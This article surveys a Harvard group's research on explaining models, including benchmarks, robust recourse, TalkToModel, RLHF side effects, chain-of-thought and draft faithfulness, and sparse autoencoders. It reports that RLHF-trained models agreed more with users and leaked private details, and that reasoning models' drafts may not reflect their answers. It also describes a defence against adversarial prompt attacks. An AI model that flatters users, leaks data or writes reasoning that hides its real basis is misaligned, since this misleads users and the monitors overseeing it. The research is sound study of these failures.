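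Han and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for choosing between methods. If the black box is a linear formula, the explanation should recover that formula. Suppose a model computes 3a + b for a case with a = 1 and b = 10. Vanilla Gradients passes because it returns the weights, 3 and 1. Gradient × Input returns 3 and 10, the amounts a and b contribute to the total, so it fails. LIME and SHAP fail in the same way on continuous data, so the researchers recommend gradients or C-LIME for that data, and LIME or SHAP for yes-or-no features.

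The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know how the model would respond to a small change. But someone asking where a score of 13 came from may well want to know that b contributed 10 of it, in which case the method that fails the test gives the more useful answer.

### What OpenXAI measures

The same issue affects *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), the group's public benchmark. It combines seven real tabular datasets and one synthetic one with ready-made models, six explanation methods and eleven measures. Six of the measures are those used for agreement in the disagreement study, but here they compare an explanation with a known correct answer. Two more test faithfulness without a known answer by altering the features an explanation ranks as important, or those it ranks as unimportant, and recording how much the prediction changes. The last three measure stability,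 or how much an explanation changes when the case changes slightly. OpenXAI checks fairness by comparing the results for different groups of people, such as men and women.

It is hard to know the correct explanation for a model's prediction, because the model may not use the features that really determine the outcome. If income and postcode are correlated, an accurate model may rely on postcode even if only income matters, and an explanation that named postcode would be right about the model. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generated synthetic data with independent features, so that an accurate model has to use the right ones. For real data they used logistic regression, whose weights researchers can read directly.

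On a set of applications for home-equity credit, Vanilla Gradients had a feature agreement of 1.00 with those weights. LIME scored 0.91 and SHAP only 0.195, barely above the 0.149 of random scores. SHAP's low score mostly reflects the choice of the weights as the correct answer. Gradients of a logistic regression are proportional to its weights, so Vanilla Gradients is guaranteed a perfect score, while SHAP computes contributions, as in the example of 3 and 10. Gradient × Input, which also computes contributions, scored 0.205. LIME's high score suggests that the benchmark used a version that adds noise to the values.

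The stability results are harder to dismiss. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on average, while LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad scored about the same as random explanations. But stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, since a method that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable and useless.

### Advice that survives a model update

People who get an unfavourable decision from a model may care less about the reasons than about what to do next. Algorithmic recourse is advice on what they could change to get a favourable decision, and the usual methods look for the smallest change that would work. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) pointed out in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* that the model may be different by the time the person makes the change.

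Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income score plus savings score reaches 10. The lender tells an applicant who scores 4 on each to raise the income score to 6, which is just enough. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer data, and the new model multiplies the income score by 0.9 and the savings score by 1.1. The applicant returns with a total of 5.4 + 4.4 = 9.8 and is refused again. Advice that asks for the smallest change takes people only just over the threshold, so even a small shift in the model can make it fail.

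The group's method, ROAR, looks for advice x″ that holds up under the worst plausible update:

x″ = arg min over x″ in A of max over δ in Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″).

A is the set of changes a person could make, which excludes altering age or race. Δ is the set of plausible updates, and M_δ is the model after update δ. The loss ℓ is large when M_δ would still refuse the person, c is the cost of moving from x to x″, and λ sets the weight of that cost. The algorithm alternates between finding the most damaging update and adjusting the advice to withstand it. In the lender example, if either weight could move by up to 0.1, the worst case is that both fall to 0.9. Fully safe advice would then be to raise income to about 7.1, an increase of 3.1 points, compared with 2 for the lowest-cost advice.

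Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real changes in data. For logistic regression, it compared with a standard method as follows, where cost is the total change across all features:

| Change in the data | Standard advice still valid | Cost | ROAR advice still valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan records, after corrections | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| California business loans, over time | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
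| Portuguese students, at another school | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |

The gains in validity are large, but the cost tripled on the German data, contrary to the paper's statement that the gains come without a substantial increase in cost. A theorem limits the extra cost, but it offers little reassurance because, at 95% confidence, one term of the limit is already about 1.2 times the greatest possible distance between any two people in the data. ROAR is also weaker on neural networks, which it approximates with LIME. On the German data, only 78% of its advice worked even on the network it was meant for.

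Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, still used ROAR as one of three leading methods, in 7,020 runs on 39 datasets. They found that robust advice also widens disparities between groups, because it steers people towards profiles that are common among those already approved, which tend to be those of the majority. They suggest that lenders share the burden. Retraining usually yields many equally accurate models, so a lender could deploy one that approves people who followed its earlier advice.

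### Whether to explain black boxes at all

Cynthia Rudin, who wrote a 2017 paper with Lakkaraju on interpretable rules for choosing treatments, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and that courts and hospitals should use inherently interpretable models. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, her main argument is that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader may not know where.

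The argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough. In 2023 slides from Duke University, Rudin says the choice between accuracy and interpretability is generally a false dichotomy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. As an example of the danger, it describes how Google replaced the official air-quality index with a company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin was still making the case in August 2026, in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. A Rashomon set is the collection of all models that predict about equally well, and the larger it is, the better the chance that it includes a simple one.

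Krishna and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are still worth studying because complex models are often more accurate and many are proprietary. A third reason, from their interviews, is that companies already rely on these methods. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a fellowship programme, Lakkaraju says that explanations matter in specific situations, such as when a patient sues a hospital over a procedure that went wrong, but doesn't claim that every decision needs one. Lakkaraju also points out that an automated tool can repeat a mistake across a whole state or country, whereas one bad decision-maker can do only limited damage.

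Rudin's argument is stronger than the group's for tabular data. Lakkaraju's own decision sets came within about two points of the best black box on bail and school records, and most of the group's tests of explanations used tabular data. A court that can choose its model has little reason to use a black box and then have to decide whether to believe LIME or SHAP. The group's argument is stronger for images and text, where readable models are harder to build, and for outsiders who have to examine a model that someone else chose.

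Later theory supports Rudin's worry about fidelity but does not rule out fixing the problem. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an explanation of a single prediction reveals nothing definite about a potentially complex model unless something else is known, such as that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. The paper casts doubt on whether current methods are appropriate under the EU's AI Act, and does not settle whether richer explanations could be.

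Recourse remains a problem even if everyone adopts readable models. The standard advice in the table above came from logistic regression, one of the most readable kinds of model, and retraining still invalidated 46% to 71% of it.

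## From 2023: large language models

At first the group used language models mainly to explain other models. Practitioners were struggling with explanation software, partly because they didn't know which method to choose. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presented a chat program that answers their questions about any classifier of tabular data. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

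A doctor might ask TalkToModel what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body-mass index rose by 10. A small language model, T5, translates the question into commands to keep the rows with age above 30, add 10 to the body-mass index, and run the diabetes model. An ordinary program executes the commands and puts the results into prewritten sentences. In the paper's example, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

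T5 doesn't write any of the answer, so it can't make up a number. But it can misinterpret the question, and then the doctor gets a correct answer to a different question. On test questions, the largest T5 produced exactly the right commands 77% of the time for diabetes data, 66% for COMPAS and 64% for German Credit. When the commands had a structure that wasn't in its training data, the figures ranged from 24% to 51%.

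The program also has to resolve the disagreement problem for users, who expect one answer when they ask which features mattered most. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, adds random noise to the features each ranks highest, and keeps the explanation for which the noise changes the prediction most. This is convenient, but Han and colleagues had found that the choice of test largely determines which method scores best.

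Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals to compare TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Each person used each system on five questions about a diabetes model. The healthcare workers attempted 86% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they attempted 75% and got 66% of those right. Overall, they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

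The professionals correctly answered every question they attempted with TalkToModel, but only seven of the 13 said they would be more likely to use it in future. One preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without such help. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required several steps through its menus, so the study is mostly evidence that asking a question is easier than working through menus. It didn't test whether doctors who understood the model this way made better decisions.

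### What preference training changed

By 2024 the group was studying language models themselves. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people chose and one they rejected. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) asked whether RLHF makes models more trustworthy. Aaron Li was then a master's student at Harvard and later began a doctorate at Berkeley.

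They started with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the chosen answers. From there they tried two ways of learning from the pairs. One, PPO, relies on a separate reward model r, which estimates the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x as

exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. PPO then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its fine-tuned version. The other way, DPO, directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model.

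The models were Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The data were about 100,000 examples from a public Anthropic collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The changes below are averages over the four models and both methods, relative to the models before any of this training.

| Aspect | Test | Change after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete about 2,400 sentences; a detector scores the worst of five attempts | Negligible |
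| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 biased statements | Agreement up 150% |
| Ethics | Say whether 983 wrong actions are wrong | Errors down 31% |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 questions that invite false ones | Accuracy down 25% |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details given earlier in the conversation | Leaks up 12% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the damage on stereotypes and truthfulness, whereas the privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO. Toxicity rose slightly with fine-tuning and then fell again. Li and colleagues traced this to the data, in which 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones were highly toxic. Imitating the chosen answers therefore raised toxicity slightly, while learning from the pairs of chosen and rejected answers reduced it.

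The ethics result, the only clear improvement, is weaker than it looks because every action in that test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the right answer. In the stereotype test, "yes, I agree" always counted as bias. A model that simply became readier to say yes would therefore improve on ethics and get worse on stereotypes, as these models did. Li and colleagues suggest that RLHF made the models more inclined to agree with users, but only to explain the stereotype result. Adding some harmless actions to the ethics test would have shown whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

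The privacy test is also narrower than its name suggests. In an example prompt, the instructions forbid revealing phone numbers, and the user supplies several people's numbers and then asks for one of them. A model fails if it follows the user's request and gives the number. That is a real fault, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would reveal private data from its training.

The researchers adapted influence functions to find out which training examples were responsible. These functions estimate how a model's error on a test case would change if one training example counted for more. Most of the examples the researchers picked out as likely causes got scores that matched intuition. They proposed using the scores to delete harmful examples but did not retrain a model to see if this helped.

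None of the four models had more than about seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues did not test larger ones but expected similar trends, because earlier research had found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy in these respects. OpenAI and Meta had already used preference data with extra safety labels for GPT-4 and Llama 2. The study supports the claim that general-purpose preference data won't reliably produce truthfulness or privacy, but not the broader claim that RLHF makes models less trustworthy.

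Others in the group looked for safeguards that don't depend on this training. Aounon Kumar, a postdoc since 2023, was first author of *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024). Its method, erase-and-check, deletes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request by itself, the method will still catch that request after an attacker adds distracting text up to a set length. Tessa Han, Kumar and colleagues built MedSafetyBench (2024), a collection of harmful medical requests with safe responses, for testing and improving models in medicine. Martin Pawelczyk, another postdoc, worked on "in-context unlearning", which tries to cancel the effect of particular training examples through the prompt instead of by retraining the model.

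### Does the written reasoning matter?

A language model can also appear to explain itself through its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer. A doctor who reads it may take it for the actual reason behind a diagnosis. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) interfered with this reasoning to test whether it was faithful, meaning that the model actually used it to reach the answer. They found that models relied on it heavily for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

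In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried to make such reasoning more faithful. Dan Ley is a doctoral student in the group, and Sree Harsha Tanneru was a master's student who later joined Google DeepMind. According to Lakkaraju's CV, OpenAI's o1 system card featured the paper.

Their measure came from Lanham and colleagues. Suppose a model reasons in four steps and answers 120. The researchers show it the question again with none of the steps, then with the first one, two, three and all four, and record the probability that it answers 120 each time. The faithfulness score is the area above the curve of these probabilities, so it is higher when the model needs to read more of the steps before reaching its answer. If the probability is 100% from the start, the steps made no difference and the score is 0. If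 it climbs evenly from 0% to 100%, the score is 0.5.

This tests whether the model needs its reasoning, which isn't quite the same as whether the reasoning is true. A model that can recall a fact without reasoning scores 0 even if its explanation is accurate. Ley and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B but less faithful, and they attribute GPT-4's low faithfulness score on one dataset to the fact that it did just as well without reasoning. So at least part of the reported conflict between accuracy and faithfulness comes from how faithfulness is measured.

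They tried three remedies on algebra problems, logic puzzles and the truthfulness questions that Li and colleagues used:

- **Examples in the prompt.** Showing a model samples of faithful reasoning usually raised its score, but often at some cost in accuracy.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on faithful reasoning helped on some datasets and not others. On the truthfulness questions, it made Llama more faithful but cut its accuracy by about 20%.
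- **Activation editing.** The researchers trained simple classifiers to find which of Llama's attention heads (components that carry information between words) best predicted faithful reasoning. They then shifted the output of the top two, four or eight heads in the "faithful" direction. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both of the main datasets for this test.

GPT-3.5-Turbo improved substantially only on the logic puzzles, where fine-tuning on its most faithful reasoning raised its score from 0.40 to 0.51. Accuracy fell from 47% to between 43% and 45%, a drop within the margin of error. But fine-tuning on reasoning that was not selected for faithfulness also raised the score, to 0.49. On algebra, neither version beat the original 0.64. Selecting faithful examples, the new idea, therefore added very little here. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-4 because of errors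 in OpenAI's interface.

### Drafts and answers

The models in that study reasoned only when prompted to. Newer "reasoning models" write a long private draft before answering, trying several approaches and backtracking. Some safety proposals depend on people or other models monitoring these drafts. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of editing the drafts. Zidi Xiong is a doctoral student in the group, and Zhenting Qi was a master's student there.

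They tested six open models on 198 hard science questions from GPQA and 88 factual questions from MMLU, all multiple-choice. Four were smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other two, QwQ-32B and Skywork-OR1, were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

In one test, the researchers inserted a false step, such as a restatement of the options with every label moved along by one. A faithful model could either point out the mistake and keep its conclusion, or accept the step and change its conclusion to match. It failed if it carried on as though the step weren't there. In another test, they changed the draft's conclusion, either by simply declaring a different answer or by adding a plausible argument for it, and checked whether the final answer followed. They also compared the answer the model gave immediately with the one it gave after writing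 an explanation. These are the averages on GPQA, using drafts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B:

| Model | Handled the false step faithfully | Same answer with or without an explanation | Followed the altered conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 46% | 49% | 40% |
| R1-8B | 46% | 68% | 44% |
| R1-14B | 55% | 71% | 46% |
| R1-32B | 58% | 67% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 84% | 20% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 56% | 67% | 30% |

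QwQ's faithfulness depended heavily on how the false step began. When the researchers moved the labels in a step that continued the reasoning, QwQ handled the change faithfully 40% of the time, compared with 69% when the step went back to check the options.

Xiong and colleagues call the middle column "draft reliance" because they reason that a model whose answer doesn't change must have taken it from the draft. That name is misleading. On GPQA, QwQ had the highest reliance and the lowest agreement with the altered conclusion, so its answer was stable but usually differed from the one at the end of the draft. It may have been following the original argument, which the researchers left in place earlier in the draft. This is sensible behaviour if the goal is accuracy, as they acknowledge, because a bare statement at the end of a long argument is poor evidence against it.

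Skywork-OR1 is R1-32B after further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two helps show the effect of that training. Agreement with the altered conclusion fell by 11 percentage points on GPQA and by 32 on MMLU. If other models behave the same way, it will become harder to control a model by editing its draft as developers use more of this training. The result is less worrying for someone who only reads the drafts. Nobody plants a false conclusion in normal use, so the study doesn't show how often an unedited draft would mislead a monitor.

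The experiments covered only open models of at most 32 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. *Lie to Me* (2026) examines the same question of faithfulness in open reasoning models. Its prompts and annotations are public, so others could repeat the work on newer models.

### Topics inside the model

A different approach is to examine the model's internal activity rather than what it writes. Usha Bhalla and Alex Oesterling, two doctoral students, had worked on this for images. Their method SpLiCE (2024) describes an image's representation in CLIP, a model that links pictures and text, as a short weighted list of concepts. They and their colleagues then turned to language models in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

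For each token (a word or part of one), a language model's internal state is a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in the Gemma model they studied. Nobody can tell what any one of these numbers means. A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a much longer one of about 16,000 features, with only about 20 active at a time, and learns to rebuild the original list from the active ones. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can name, but many stand for trivia, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

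Bhalla and colleagues blame the training, which treats every token as unrelated to its neighbours. In a passage on photosynthesis, the topic stays the same from word to word while the grammar keeps changing. They therefore set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and added a training term that rewards these for staying similar between adjacent tokens. Let zᵢ be the high-level features for a token in passage i, and zᵢ′ those for the token just before it. The term for that pair is

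−log [ exp s(zᵢ, zᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp s(zᵢ, zⱼ′) ],

where s measures similarity (1 means the same direction) and j runs over all the passages in the training batch. A mirror-image term compares each earlier token with all the later ones.

The denominator penalises features that never change, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. In a batch of two passages, one on photosynthesis and one on a court case, the penalty is 0.37 if a token's features have a similarity of 0.9 to those of its neighbour and 0.1 to those from the other passage. If the features are identical everywhere, both similarities are 1 and the penalty rises to 0.69. Training thus favours features that persist within a passage but differ between passages. The remaining 80% of features have no such constraint and capture whatever the high-level features leave out, which is mostly grammar.

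The researchers trained the new autoencoders on Pythia-160m and Gemma2-2b and compared them with two existing designs. To see what the features captured, they trained simple classifiers to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new features did much better on subject and source question, with little or no loss on part of speech. When they replaced the new term with a plain penalty on change between neighbours, accuracy on Pythia fell by 7 points for subject and 10 for source question, so simple smoothing doesn't explain the gain.

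The improvement was in the kind of thing the features represent. On Gemma, they accounted for 75% of the variation in the model's activity, about the same as the two rival designs (75% and 76%). They were also no easier to describe individually. When another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active, the predictions scored 0.83 for all three designs.

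Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to the same Anthropic preference data that Li and colleagues had used for RLHF. Features for crime and violence were more active in the answers people rejected, as one would hope. So were features for formal language and quotations, because raters often had to choose between a long harmful answer and a short irrelevant one, and chose the irrelevant one. A model trained on such choices could learn to avoid a request instead of answering it well. A researcher could also have found the difference in length by counting words, but only after thinking to check it.

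The new features also worked better for steering, or turning a feature up to change what the model writes. When researchers turned features up strongly, those from existing autoencoders often made the model repeat a word, while the high-level features changed the topic and kept the text coherent. This result is an average over 30 features, judged by a language model with some manual checks. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether the advantage holds in a large one.

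### Regulation and the group today

Lakkaraju has become more involved in policy over the same period. In 2022 Lakkaraju was selected for the US government's National AI Advisory Committee but could not serve because of citizenship rules. Lakkaraju lists closing the gaps between AI research and regulation as a research interest, and co-organised workshops on "regulatable" machine learning at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 and 2024. The idea is that a rule can work only if researchers know how to comply with it and how to check compliance.

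A law might give people a right to know why a model refused them a loan, and a lender could comply by giving them the model's chain of thought. But after the work of Ley and colleagues, nobody can assume that the chain of thought states the real reason.

*Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), by Oesterling, Bhalla, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Lakkaraju, turns the broad principles of a 2022 White House document into recommendations for practitioners, researchers and policymakers. Those principles include privacy, protection from discrimination, and notice and explanation. Lakkaraju was also one of many co-authors on *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025 with Rishi Bommasani as first author. It argues that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help to produce more evidence, but leaves open how strict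 the rules should be.

The 2025 version of Lakkaraju's CV lists three postdocs: Pawelczyk, Kumar and Shichang Zhang. Zhang joined in 2024 and worked on how post-training changes a model's knowledge, truthfulness and refusals. Ley, Oesterling, Bhalla and Xiong were still doctoral students, along with Paul Hamilton and Jenny Wang at the Business School and Elita Lobo at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Qi was the only master's student. The group's longest-running current grant is a National Science Foundation award of $550,664 for 2023 to 2028. In June 2026 Harvard still listed Lakkaraju as an assistant professor.
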